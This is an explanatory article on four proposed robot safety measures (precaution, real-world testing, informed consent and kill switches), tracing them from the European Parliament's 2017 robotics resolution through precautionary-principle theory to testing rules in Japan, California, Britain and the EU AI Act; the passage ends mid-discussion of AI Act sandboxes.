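# Four safety measures proposed for robots: precaution, real-world testing, informed consent and kill switches

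## What are the four measures, and who proposed them?

Four measures recur in proposals for making robots safe. Developers should follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty about a serious possible harm is no reason to postpone measures against it. They should test robots in real-life conditions, among people or traffic, as well as in the laboratory. They should obtain informed consent from the people who deal with a robot, which means that those people know what will happen and what the risks are, agree voluntarily, and can refuse or withdraw. They should also give the robot a kill switch that turns it off. All four measures appear in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution in which the Parliament asked for European legislation on increasingly autonomous machines.

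### Robots, switches and safe states

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically with some independence. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, detects a table leg and steers round it without help. Self-driving cars and drones are also robots, but even a sophisticated share-trading program is not, because it has no body. The European Parliament's list of the traits of a "smart robot" is similar. It includes autonomy through sensors or the exchange of data, "at least a minor physical support", behaviour that adapts to the environment and the absence of biological life, with learning from experience as an optional trait.

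An off-switch is any means by which a person ends a system's operation, such as the power button on a vacuum cleaner or the stop button on an escalator. "Kill switch" is a more dramatic name for the same thing. Human override is a person's broader power to correct, take over or reverse what a system is doing, including by switching it off. For example, a driver who brakes to cancel cruise control overrides the car without turning it off.

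A safe state is a condition in which the machine presents no unacceptable risk. Switching off a kitchen blender puts it in a safe state, but switching off a car on a motorway may not. A car with a dead engine in the middle lane is in great danger. It would be much safer on the hard shoulder with its warning lights flashing, which requires power.

### The resolution of February 2017

The resolution began in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, was the rapporteur, the member who steers a text through committee. The committee approved her report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). Its text, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is dated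 27 January. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the procedural summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

Safety measures take up a small part of the document. Members were more concerned with who pays when a robot causes damage. They asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated machines. The request for real-life testing is in paragraph 23 of the resolution's main text. The clauses on precaution, consent and kill switches are in an annex, the Charter on Robotics, which contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and two model "licences", one for designers and one for users.

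Under the heading "Precaution" in the engineers' code, the European Parliament asked researchers to anticipate the safety effects of their work, "taking due precautions, proportional to the level of protection", while encouraging progress. Parliament did not define the precautionary principle, and the phrase about proportion is unclear because the code does not say whose protection is at stake or who sets the level. Elsewhere in the resolution, members called for a cautious approach that would not stifle innovation. The most concrete demands are that funding bodies request a risk assessment with every robotics research proposal, and that anyone who operates a robotic system base its operation on a thorough risk assessment.

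The European Parliament was more emphatic about testing. In paragraph 23, it described trials in real-life scenarios as "essential for the identification and assessment of the risks" that robots might entail, and as necessary for developing the technology beyond the laboratory. Members worried about barriers that slow such trials, particularly in cities and on roads. They asked the Commission for uniform criteria that member states would use to choose where to allow experiments, again in compliance with the precautionary principle. The designers' licence adds the condition that a research ethics committee should approve the plan before a designer tests a robot in a real environment.

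The engineers' code also has a rule that research should normally expose people to no more risk than they meet in ordinary life. This is not fully consistent with paragraph 23, under which real-life trials are partly meant to find out what the risks are. An ethics committee therefore has to approve a trial based on a risk estimate that the trial may show to be wrong.

Researchers should obtain informed consent "prior to any man-machine interaction", according to a clause oddly placed under "Privacy", in a paragraph that otherwise deals with personal data. Read literally, "any" covers even a pedestrian who steps aside for a delivery robot, and the code contains no exception for bystanders. A narrower reading, limited to research participants, seems likelier because the European Parliament wrote the code for research and development, where scientists already ask participants to sign consent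 forms.

The kill switch appears in the licence for designers, who should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" consistent with reasonable design objectives. Opting out means withdrawing from dealing with the robot, perhaps because a companion robot has become tiresome or has a camera running in the bedroom. "Kill switch" suggests danger, and the committee had presented the idea that way in January. According to Robohub, members wanted people to be able to turn robots off in emergencies. Someone who wants privacy may need a different control, in a different place, from someone who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague. The Parliament did not specify who may use the switch, how fast the robot must stop, or in what condition it should come to rest.

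The resolution has only a single line on kill switches, but it discusses human control in several other places. The European Parliament considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". It wanted a human surgeon to keep the final decision on how a medical robot carries out a treatment, and it drew attention to drivers' reaction times when they must take over from an automated car without warning. The engineers' code also has a clause on "reversibility", under which users should be able to undo a robot's last action or a sequence of actions. Members also warned that hacking or switching off a robotic device inside the human body could endanger the patient's life.

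### Where the wording came from

The kill-switch clause is worded almost the same as one in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, which the computer scientist Laurel Riek and the philosopher Don Howard of the University of Notre Dame presented at the We Robot conference in 2014. They wrote for everyone who designs, studies or markets robots that work close to people, and demanded "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" to the fullest degree that "reasonable design objectives" would allow. The resolution also repeats their phrases about respect for "human frailty" and the deactivation of video monitors during intimate procedures, but does not credit them. The borrowing probably happened in the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit, which helped draw up the charter.

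The Parliament's wording differs slightly from Riek and Howard's. Riek and Howard required as much of an off-switch as reasonable design objectives allowed. In the Parliament's version, the switch only had to be consistent with the design objectives, which is a weaker demand because a manufacturer could meet it with a modest switch where a better one was feasible. The Parliament's demand on consent was stronger. Riek and Howard wanted designers to "facilitate" consent as far as reasonable design objectives allowed, whereas the Parliament wanted consent before any interaction.

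Riek and Howard were cautious about consent because they expected shops and other businesses to use robots as sales agents. They thought it unfeasible to collect consent from every customer, especially when customers had to deal with the robot to get a necessary service. They argued that in such settings the burden of managing risk shifts from the person who meets the robot to the people who design and sell it. The Parliament's clause contains no similar argument.

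Riek and Howard listed the kill switch without giving a comparable argument for it. Their discussion of control concentrates on handover, when a robot passes control back to a person. They feared that operators would grow so used to automation that they would not be paying attention when they had to take over. They proposed designing systems that require occasional human input, with planned handovers to maintain the operator's skills. This places demands on the operator as well as the machine, and an off-switch alone does not meet them.

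An earlier British text also influenced the charter. In September 2010 two UK research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for arts and humanities, brought together a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group published five rules online in 2011 and in a journal in 2017 (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, *Principles of robotics*). The rules treat robots as tools for which humans are always responsible, so they address the people who design, sell and use robots. The Parliament's licence for designers repeats the third rule, that robots should be designed using processes "which assure their safety and security", with one verb changed.

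Boden and colleagues mention off-switches only once in the British text, in the commentary on a rule about complying with the law, where their example concerns privacy. A robot that looks after a vulnerable person might usefully collect information round the clock and send it to a hospital, but the person also has a right to privacy and a right to refuse treatment. An off-switch is one way for the designer to respect those rights. None of the five rules deals with precaution or informed consent by name. The group wanted public standards and tests that would assure people, before a robot reached the market, that its makers had taken every safeguard. Unlike the Parliament, it did not promote trials on city streets.

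UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, COMEST, adopted a report on robotics in September 2017, seven months after the Parliament's vote. It recommended, among other things, a complete ban on developing and using autonomous weapons, rather than safeguards that a designer could add, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned with armaments, had prompted the commission to take up the subject. The earlier British group had made an exception for national security in its rule against robot weapons. The Parliament, writing about civil robots, only told users not to turn a robot into a weapon.

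Scientists for Global Responsibility report that COMEST also distinguished deterministic robots from cognitive ones. A deterministic robot is controlled by algorithms and behaves predictably, while a cognitive robot can learn from experience, from human teachers and potentially on its own. This difference affects all four measures, most clearly testing. A trial of a deterministic robot remains informative as long as its software stays the same, but a cognitive robot's behaviour may change after testing.

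### From a request to the AI Act

The resolution did not bind robot makers. Under the EU treaties, the Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law but cannot propose one itself. The Commission may decline, but it must then give its reasons, as Robohub noted at the time. The charter was weaker still. The Parliament asked the Commission only to take the charter's principles into account when proposing legislation, and it described the engineers' code as voluntary. The text provides for no authority to issue or revoke the "licences", and the one for designers is a list of sentences that begin "You should".

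Binding rules came with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which covers robots insofar as they contain AI systems. The EU's two legislators signed it on 13 June 2024, according to the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act prohibits some practices and attaches its main safety duties to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in employment, education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device. Separate articles cover real-world testing, the consent of test participants, and human oversight, including a stop button. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended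 the Act. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The previous date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Even the 2028 date may not apply directly to robots that count legally as machinery, because the amendment also moved the EU's machinery law to a different section of the Act's list of product laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this change as a move to a sectoral approach.

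### When each measure acts

The four measures apply at different times. Suppose a company is developing a delivery robot for pavements. Precaution applies before release, when engineers set limits on the robot's weight and speed, and when the company or a regulator decides whether to put it on the street while nobody knows how children and dogs will react to it. Real-world testing applies during trials, when the public already shares the pavement with the robot but the company can still change the design. Informed consent applies at each encounter. A customer who orders a parcel can agree in advance, but a passer-by has no chance to agree before meeting the robot. The kill switch applies once something has gone wrong, or when somebody notices that it is about to.

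The measures also depend on one another. Informed consent depends on good testing, because nobody can knowingly accept a risk that the company has not yet measured. Trials need a kill switch from the first day, because they put a robot among people when its makers know least about how it will behave.

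## What does the precautionary principle ask of robot makers and regulators?

The European Parliament told robotics researchers to follow the precautionary principle but did not define it, so anyone who wants to comply has to look for a definition in older texts. Most of those texts are about pollution, and they differ on how strict the principle is. On a mild reading, a robot maker cannot put off fixing a suspected danger just because engineers are still arguing about it. On a strict reading, the company may have to keep the robot in the laboratory until it has shown that the robot is safe.

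### Rio, Wingspread and Brussels

The most quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The commentary in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration* describes anticipation as central to this principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) traces the idea to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s. He also quotes a much blunter version from the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed when nobody fully understands their potential adverse effects.

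Past failures explain much of the precautionary principle's appeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because there was no scientific proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

In 1998 around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and went further than Rio. SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if some causes and effects remain unproven. It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent instead of the public. The participants wanted people to apply this approach to "all human endeavors", which would include robotics,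 although their examples were problems such as toxic substances and climate change.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the most useful text for a regulator, because it sets out how to apply the principle, though only as non-binding guidance. The EU treaty prescribed the principle only for the environment and did not define it. The Commission argued that it also covered human, animal and plant health. The principle therefore applies to a robot that might break someone's hip, but probably not to one that might take someone's job.

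The communication also clears up a puzzling phrase in the Parliament's resolution, which asks for precautions "proportional to the level of protection". The Commission had written "proportional to the *chosen* level of protection", meaning that a public authority first decides how much risk society should accept and then picks measures to match. The Commission considered the first step an "eminently political" decision.

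### Harm, evidence and remedy

Any version of the principle has three parts: the harm people fear, the evidence they need before acting, and the remedy. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls these parts a "tripod", a term from the legal literature, and treats each as adjustable. The Rio and Wingspread versions differ in all three.

| Part | Rio (weaker) | Wingspread (stronger) |
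|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence required | Less than full scientific certainty | Less than full proof of cause and effect, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Remedy | States may not postpone cost-effective measures | Somebody should take precautionary measures, after an open process that examines the alternatives |

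The most important difference, in the last row, is that the Wingspread Statement makes the threat itself a reason to act, while the Rio Declaration only removes scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Under Rio, a state can still do nothing for some other reason, such as the price of the measure.

Deciding how much evidence should trigger precaution is harder than the table suggests. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. The European Commission thought that decision-makers should consider even a minority scientific view, provided that the scientists who hold it are credible. But people disagree about which threats are realistic, and much of the current argument about AI is over this question. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper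 on states' obligation to regulate AI, quotes the Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed a Californian bill on advanced AI models because it saw "no basis in reality" for the bill's nightmare scenarios. Someone who fully accepts the precautionary principle could make the same objection, since the objection is that the evidence has not reached the threshold.

Remedies vary at least as much. Sunstein passes on a list by the lawyer Richard Stewart, who distinguished four versions of the principle, mostly by what the regulator does. Applied to a robot arm that works beside people, they would look roughly like this:

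- Under the non-preclusion version, the regulator may act although the evidence is incomplete.
- Under the margin-of-safety version, it caps the arm's speed well below the level at which tests have found injuries.
- Under the best-available-technology version, it requires the best collision sensors on the market, unless the maker shows that the arm presents no appreciable risk.
- Under the prohibitory version, it bans the arm unless the maker shows the same thing.

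Sunstein adds that one can invent a precautionary principle for every regulatory tool. One of his examples is a duty to tell people about an uncertain risk, which in robotics would resemble the informed consent that the Parliament wanted.

### A humanoid in a care home

Suppose a manufacturer wants to put a walking humanoid robot in a care home to check on residents at night and help them out of bed. The robot weighs 60 kilograms and is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only while its motors are powered and controlled. A regulator who follows the Commission's communication would start with a four-step scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, rather than by deciding whether to ban the robot.

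The regulator identifies the hazard, which is that the robot may fall on somebody. It characterises the hazard by working out how injuries depend on the robot's weight, height and speed, and on how frail the resident is. It then estimates exposure, such as how many hours a night the robot spends within falling distance of a person. Finally, it combines these findings to estimate how often residents would get hurt and how badly. The regulator probably lacks the knowledge for this last step. Engineers can calculate the force of a 60-kilogram robot falling, but may have little idea how often it will fall when a confused resident grabs its arm in the dark. The precautionary principle is meant for this situation, in which scientists have identified a danger but cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty.

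If the regulator then decides to act, its measures have to meet six tests.

The measure should be **proportionate**, achieving the chosen level of protection without aiming for zero risk, which the Commission said rarely exists. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but the regulator should look for less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well. For example, it could allow the humanoid in the laundry and corridors but not in bedrooms, or let it carry things but not lift people.

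**Non-discrimination** means treating comparable situations the same way. A foreign humanoid robot should face the same rules as a domestic one. A wheeled robot that cannot topple is a different case, so it may face less strict rules.

**Consistency** means that the measure should be similar in nature and scope to measures in equivalent areas where the data are complete. Patient hoists might serve as the comparison, since they also hold heavy equipment over frail people and care homes have used them for decades. If the regulator accepts a certain rate of injuries from hoists, it needs a reason to demand a far lower rate from the humanoid.

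**Costs and benefits.** The regulator has to compare action with inaction, in the short and long term, and include things that have no price, such as whether residents find the robot acceptable. The Commission wanted public health to carry more weight than economic considerations. That gives limited guidance here, because health is at stake with or without the robot. Without it, a resident who falls at two in the morning may lie on the floor until breakfast, and a nurse may injure her back lifting him.

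**Review.** The restriction should have no fixed end date and should last as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. Somebody therefore has to keep collecting data, or a provisional rule about bedrooms will become permanent.

The regulator may make the manufacturer produce the missing evidence, but the burden of proof does not shift automatically. EU law presumes that medicines, pesticides and food additives are dangerous until the company has done the scientific work. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that for most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, and the authorities decide case by case whether to reverse the burden. A reversal seems reasonable for the humanoid because the manufacturer, unlike the residents, has the robot, the engineers and the fall records.

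The regulator would probably allow the robot only limited use, with conditions. Another regulator could apply the same six tests and ban it, because the tests do not set an acceptable number of broken hips.

### Does the principle forbid everything?

The best-known objection is Sunstein's, to the strong version of the principle, under which any possible risk to health, safety or the environment requires regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He accepts the weak version, which he calls a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will spend any money. He argues that the strong version "leads in no direction at all" because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. In the care home, it would forbid both admitting the robot, because it might fall on someone, and keeping it out, because residents might lie injured with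 nobody to find them.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice because people notice only some of the risks, and he blames several habits of mind. People weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. They fear unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones that are statistically larger. They also focus on a terrible outcome and neglect how improbable it is. All of this would apply to robots. A humanoid that crushed a resident would be in the newspapers the next day, whereas a resident spending the night on the floor is an ordinary event in an understaffed home.

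The objection barely weakens the EU's version of the principle. Sunstein found the Commission's communication "generally quite sensible" because it requires a comparison of action with inaction. He did object to putting health before economics, partly because a very slight gain in health would not justify an enormous expense and partly because large expenses themselves harm health. The Wingspread statement is more open to the objection, though perhaps less than he suggests. In setting out the strong view, he quoted its sentences on harm and the burden of proof, but the full statement also requires examining all the alternatives, "including no action".

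In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the law professor Noah Sachs defends the strong version as a rule that firms must research the risks of their products before harm occurs. On this reading, the principle doesn't require firms to eliminate all risk, and it doesn't ignore trade-offs. This answers the charge that the principle causes paralysis well, but it leaves open what the regulator should do with the firm's research.

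#### Gardiner's restriction

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to save the precautionary principle by narrowing it. He started from maximin, a rule of decision theory under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule, so Gardiner limited it to cases that meet four conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them: nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the threats are realistic.

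An example with invented scores shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the care home scores keeping the robot out at −8, whether or not the robot is stable, because residents would go unattended at night. It scores admitting the robot at 0, a good outcome, if the robot proves stable, and at −10 if it proves unstable and falls on someone. Nobody knows how likely such a fall is.

| | Robot proves stable | Robot proves unstable | Worst score | Largest regret |
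|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the robot | 0 | −10 | −10 | 2 |
| Keep it out | −8 | −8 | −8 | 8 |

Under maximin, which compares the worst scores, the home keeps the robot out. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. If the robot proves stable, keeping it out leaves the home 8 points worse off than admitting it. If it proves unstable, admitting it leaves the home only 2 points worse off, because keeping it out also scores badly. Under minimax regret, the home therefore admits the robot. Philosophers have proposed both rules as the meaning of precaution, although they lead to opposite choices in this case.

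Gardiner's version avoids the conflict because it does not apply here. The home cares a great deal about doing better than −8, so his second condition fails. His principle would apply if a delivery company wanted to remove the speed limiter from a heavy robot near a school to save a few minutes. The gain there is small and the worst case is a child's death, so the answer is obvious to almost everyone without a principle. Steel objects more generally that Gardiner's conditions make the decision easy, whereas real policy usually involves hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule captures people's intuitions about the central cases.

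#### Steel's consistency test

Steel's own solution keeps the principle broad but limits which precautions it can justify. He requires precautions to be proportional, which he defines as meeting the requirements of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

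One version of the precautionary principle is "if there is some scientific evidence that a practice will cause serious injuries, stop it". A regulator that bans the humanoid under this version must then apply the same version to the ban. If there is also some evidence that leaving residents unattended causes serious injuries, the regulator must stop the ban too, so the ban fails the consistency test. Keeping the humanoid out of bedrooms but letting it patrol the corridor and call a nurse might pass, provided nobody has evidence of serious injuries from that arrangement. If two such arrangements pass, the home gets the cheaper one.

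Steel also explains why the principle cannot be repaired simply by requiring a minimum level of evidence before it applies, as some philosophers proposed. This requirement excludes fanciful harms, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm also meets the minimum.

Of the replies to Sunstein, Steel's is probably the most useful to a regulator, because it gives a procedure for rejecting bad precautions. But it can produce an odd result for new technology. Care homes have long records of residents who fell at night, while hardly anybody has records of humanoids in bedrooms. If the regulator sets the evidence threshold high, only the harm from falls will meet it, and the principle will favour using the robot, even though its purpose is to protect people from dangers that science has not yet confirmed. Steel would answer that the regulator should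 not choose a threshold that turns uncertainty into a reason for inaction, since he ranks that rule above the other two parts of his account, but the regulator still has to judge where such a threshold lies.

### The cost of waiting

Self-driving cars are the clearest case in which caution can lead to deaths. In a hypothetical region, human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year. Self-driving cars available today could take over all the driving and would cause 900 deaths a year, while those available in five years would cause 500. If the region admits self-driving cars now instead of waiting, it saves 100 lives a year for five years, or 500 in total. After that, the two policies give the same result.

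These numbers are made up, and the conclusion depends on unstated assumptions. One is that the cars improve at the same speed either way. If they learn from experience on the road, early release saves more than 500 lives. Another is that the public stays calm. A series of gruesome crashes could lead the government to ban self-driving cars, which would delay the good cars by some years. Each year of delay means 500 more deaths, so one year cancels the benefit of early release. If the chance of such a ban is *p* and it would delay the good cars by *D* years, early release saves lives on average only when *p* × *D* is less than 1. With a three-year delay, early release is still better if the chance of a ban is one in four, but not if it is one in two.

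The example also assumes somebody knows that the cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Establishing that takes an enormous amount of driving, and without it the region would be allowing the cars without knowing whether they will raise or lower the number of deaths, or by how much. Even if total deaths fall, different people may die, such as a pedestrian who might have been safe among human drivers.

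Critics of precaution draw a broader lesson from such drawbacks. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in 2019 that the precautionary principle undermines progress in AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a paper on American attitudes to AI, describes a dispute between people who want to apply the principle strictly and people who want an "innovation principle", with as little regulation as possible. It cites Adam Thierer for the latter view, also called "permissionless innovation", under which companies may try new things by default and the authorities step in when there is a demonstrated problem.

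Permissionless innovation is close to existing practice, since even in the EU most products reach the market without prior approval. It also suits many robots better than it suits chemicals. Asbestos takes decades to cause disease, and the link is hard to prove. When a robot vacuum cleaner trips somebody on the stairs, the cause is usually obvious within seconds and the maker can change the design. The argument is much weaker where even one accident is unacceptable, as with a surgical robot, or where thousands of machines share the same software fault.

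### Limits, bans and the AI Act

For most robots, precaution in practice means limiting their use. A city that is unsure about delivery robots can cap their weight and speed, restrict them to wide pavements or allow only a few. Caps on weight and speed limit the damage a robot can do even if engineers have misjudged how it will behave, but the robot carries less and arrives later. Such limits are easy to relax when evidence of safety comes in, so they also fit the Commission's requirement of review.

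Autonomous weapons are the main case for a ban like the one UNESCO's commission, COMEST, recommended. The precautionary argument is that nobody can be sure how such a weapon would tell soldiers from civilians in conditions its makers did not foresee, and that the harm is irreversible. Sunstein's objection applies here too, because supporters of these weapons can reply that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake. But many people oppose these weapons because they think no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They do not need the precautionary principle, since better evidence would not change their conclusion.

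The EU's AI Act is precautionary in part. Its main safety duties apply to a high-risk system even if no regulator has shown that the system has hurt anyone, and the developer has to do much of the work of showing that it complies. This is similar to the reversed burden of proof for medicines, but milder.

But the Act can sort systems into risk tiers only if legislators have some idea of which uses are dangerous, and the precautionary principle is for cases where that knowledge is incomplete. A robot with a new and poorly understood use may fall outside the high-risk categories because legislators did not anticipate that use. The timetable is not very precautionary either, since companies can sell high-risk systems under the older product laws until the postponed duties start.

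A stricter law requiring prior approval for every new robot would be difficult to apply in practice. The manufacturer of the care-home humanoid cannot show how often it falls among confused residents without letting it walk among some of them. The European Commission foresaw the same problem with hazardous substances. It wrote that until anyone can evaluate the risk to human health with sufficient certainty, the legislator may not authorise their use, "unless exceptionally for test purposes".

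## Who may test a robot among the public, and on what conditions?

The manufacturer of the care-home humanoid has to test it among residents before anyone can know how safe it is, so somebody must decide whether to allow the test. On public roads, a government agency that issues permits usually decides. In a factory, shop or home, the company and whoever runs the building often decide by themselves. They must follow general safety law but rarely need a permit for the trial. Governments wrote most permit schemes with self-driving cars in mind, and other robots fit them badly or not at all.

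### What a laboratory misses

Laboratory tests and simulations come first because they let engineers test a robot many times without endangering the public. Engineers can make a robot fall over a hundred times with nobody near it, and a simulated self-driving car can cover millions of miles. But the engineers choose the laboratory's floor, lighting and volunteers, and a simulation contains only the situations that somebody thought to program.

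People treat robots in ways that designers did not plan for. ISPR's *Incident of drunk man kicking humanoid robot raises legal questions* (2015) describes one case. Laboratory volunteers rarely kick a robot, because they know why it is there and tend to be polite. But in a care home, a resident with dementia might hit a robot, hang on to its arm or cover its cameras with a cardigan.

Streets and buildings are also less orderly than test sites. Pavements slope so that rain drains off, and low sun can blind a camera. Sometimes the software doesn't account for how people behave. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 ran on software that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

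Other failures appear only when many robots are in use at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. According to Waymo, the cars sent so many requests at once that the answers came late. A single test car would probably have received its answer within seconds.

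### Japan's special zones

Japan opened the world's first special zone for testing robots in 2003, in Fukuoka Prefecture and the cities of Fukuoka and Kitakyushu. *Intersection of “Tokku” Special Zone, Robots, and the Law* (Weng, Sugahara and colleagues, 2015) studies the zone's legal effects on humanoids. Engineers from Waseda University tested two-legged robots at several places in the zone to see how feasible they were outside the laboratory.

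"Tokku" means special zone. The local government, rather than the robot maker, applied to the national government to relax a rule in the local area. A laboratory that wanted to use a public road then asked the police for a road-use permit. The police could attach conditions, and could revoke the permit if the laboratory broke them. The zone also tested the relaxed rule, which the national government could extend to the whole country if it caused no trouble locally.

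The legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng, who led the study, thinks that legislators have to balance protection against innovation, as they did with early cars. ISPR says that British laws once required a flagman to walk in front of every car, and that these laws let the German and French car industries overtake Britain's. The comparison is a little unfair to cautious legislators, because a national industry can fall behind for many reasons. But it explains why zones are appealing, since a government can try a looser rule in one without adopting it everywhere. *Japanese Public Policy for Robots and Regulation* (Weng, 2015) lists later zones in Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba.

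National law now covers some of what the zones did. Since April 2023, companies anywhere in Japan have been able to run small, remotely supervised delivery robots on pavements at up to 6 kilometres an hour after notifying the prefecture's public safety commission. A driverless car service needs a permit from the same commission.

### California's three stages

In California, the manufacturer applies for the permits and must qualify for them in order, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). It first tests its cars with a safety driver, who sits in the car and can take over. It then tests them without one. The manufacturer can apply for deployment, which means general use on public roads, only after completing both stages.

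The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues these permits under rules that it adopted on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each of the first two stages for ordinary cars, and 500,000 miles at each stage for heavy vehicles. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives a figure of 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles. These quotas ensure that a company has testing experience, but they do not measure how safe its vehicles are.

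The manufacturer must therefore also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. According to Sidley, the DMV reviews it and may consult outside experts. An agency that licenses human drivers probably needs their help, since a safety case can depend on software details that only the manufacturer's engineers know well.

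The 2026 rules also opened California to self-driving trucks. The state had previously excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents the new rules as strengthening oversight as well as opening the market. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the state would phase in some of the rules over the following months.

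Much of the monitoring depends on what manufacturers report to the DMV, but the police now have a part in it. Previously, an officer who stopped a driverless car had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees such a car break a traffic law can issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance", which goes to the manufacturer.

The DMV can also suspend a permit. On 24 October 2023, after an accident in San Francisco earlier that month, it suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. It did so because it found that Cruise's vehicles were not safe for the public's operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video of the accident that left out the car's final movement. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown them the full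 video.

The second finding was serious because the DMV relies heavily on what manufacturers disclose. If a company hides one accident, the agency has to doubt its other reports too. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the suspension returned it to the first stage instead of banning it from the road. Without stages, the DMV would have had to choose between a complete ban and no restriction.

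### Britain's pilots

In Great Britain, a company can already test a self-driving car on public roads without a special permit, as long as the car is roadworthy and insured and a driver or remote operator is ready to take control. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for cars that nobody has to watch. The government expects the full system to be running in the second half of 2027, but it planned to let companies pilot self-driving taxis and bus-like services from spring 2026.

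The company that runs the service applies for an "automated passenger services" permit, which can last up to five years. In England, the transport secretary decides after consulting the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect. For a taxi-like service, the local taxi licensing authority must also consent. In London, this is Transport for London. The company has to publish reports on its service, including what it does for older and disabled passengers. The transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the permit.

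The need for local consent is the main difference from California, where cities cannot veto the DMV's permits. San Francisco's officials objected to robotaxi expansion in 2023 but could not stop it. A local authority is more likely to know which streets fire engines use, although it may want to protect its taxi drivers.

### The AI Act's sandboxes and Article 60

The EU's AI Act has two main routes to a real-world trial. One is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before selling it. The company and the supervising authority agree on a plan, which can include testing among the public. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July regulation that also postponed the high-risk duties, requires each member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.

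A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable if the trial injures someone. According to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu, the authority can also waive two of the usual conditions for real-world tests. Waiving the time limit seems sensible, but it is surprising that the authority can also waive the duty to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

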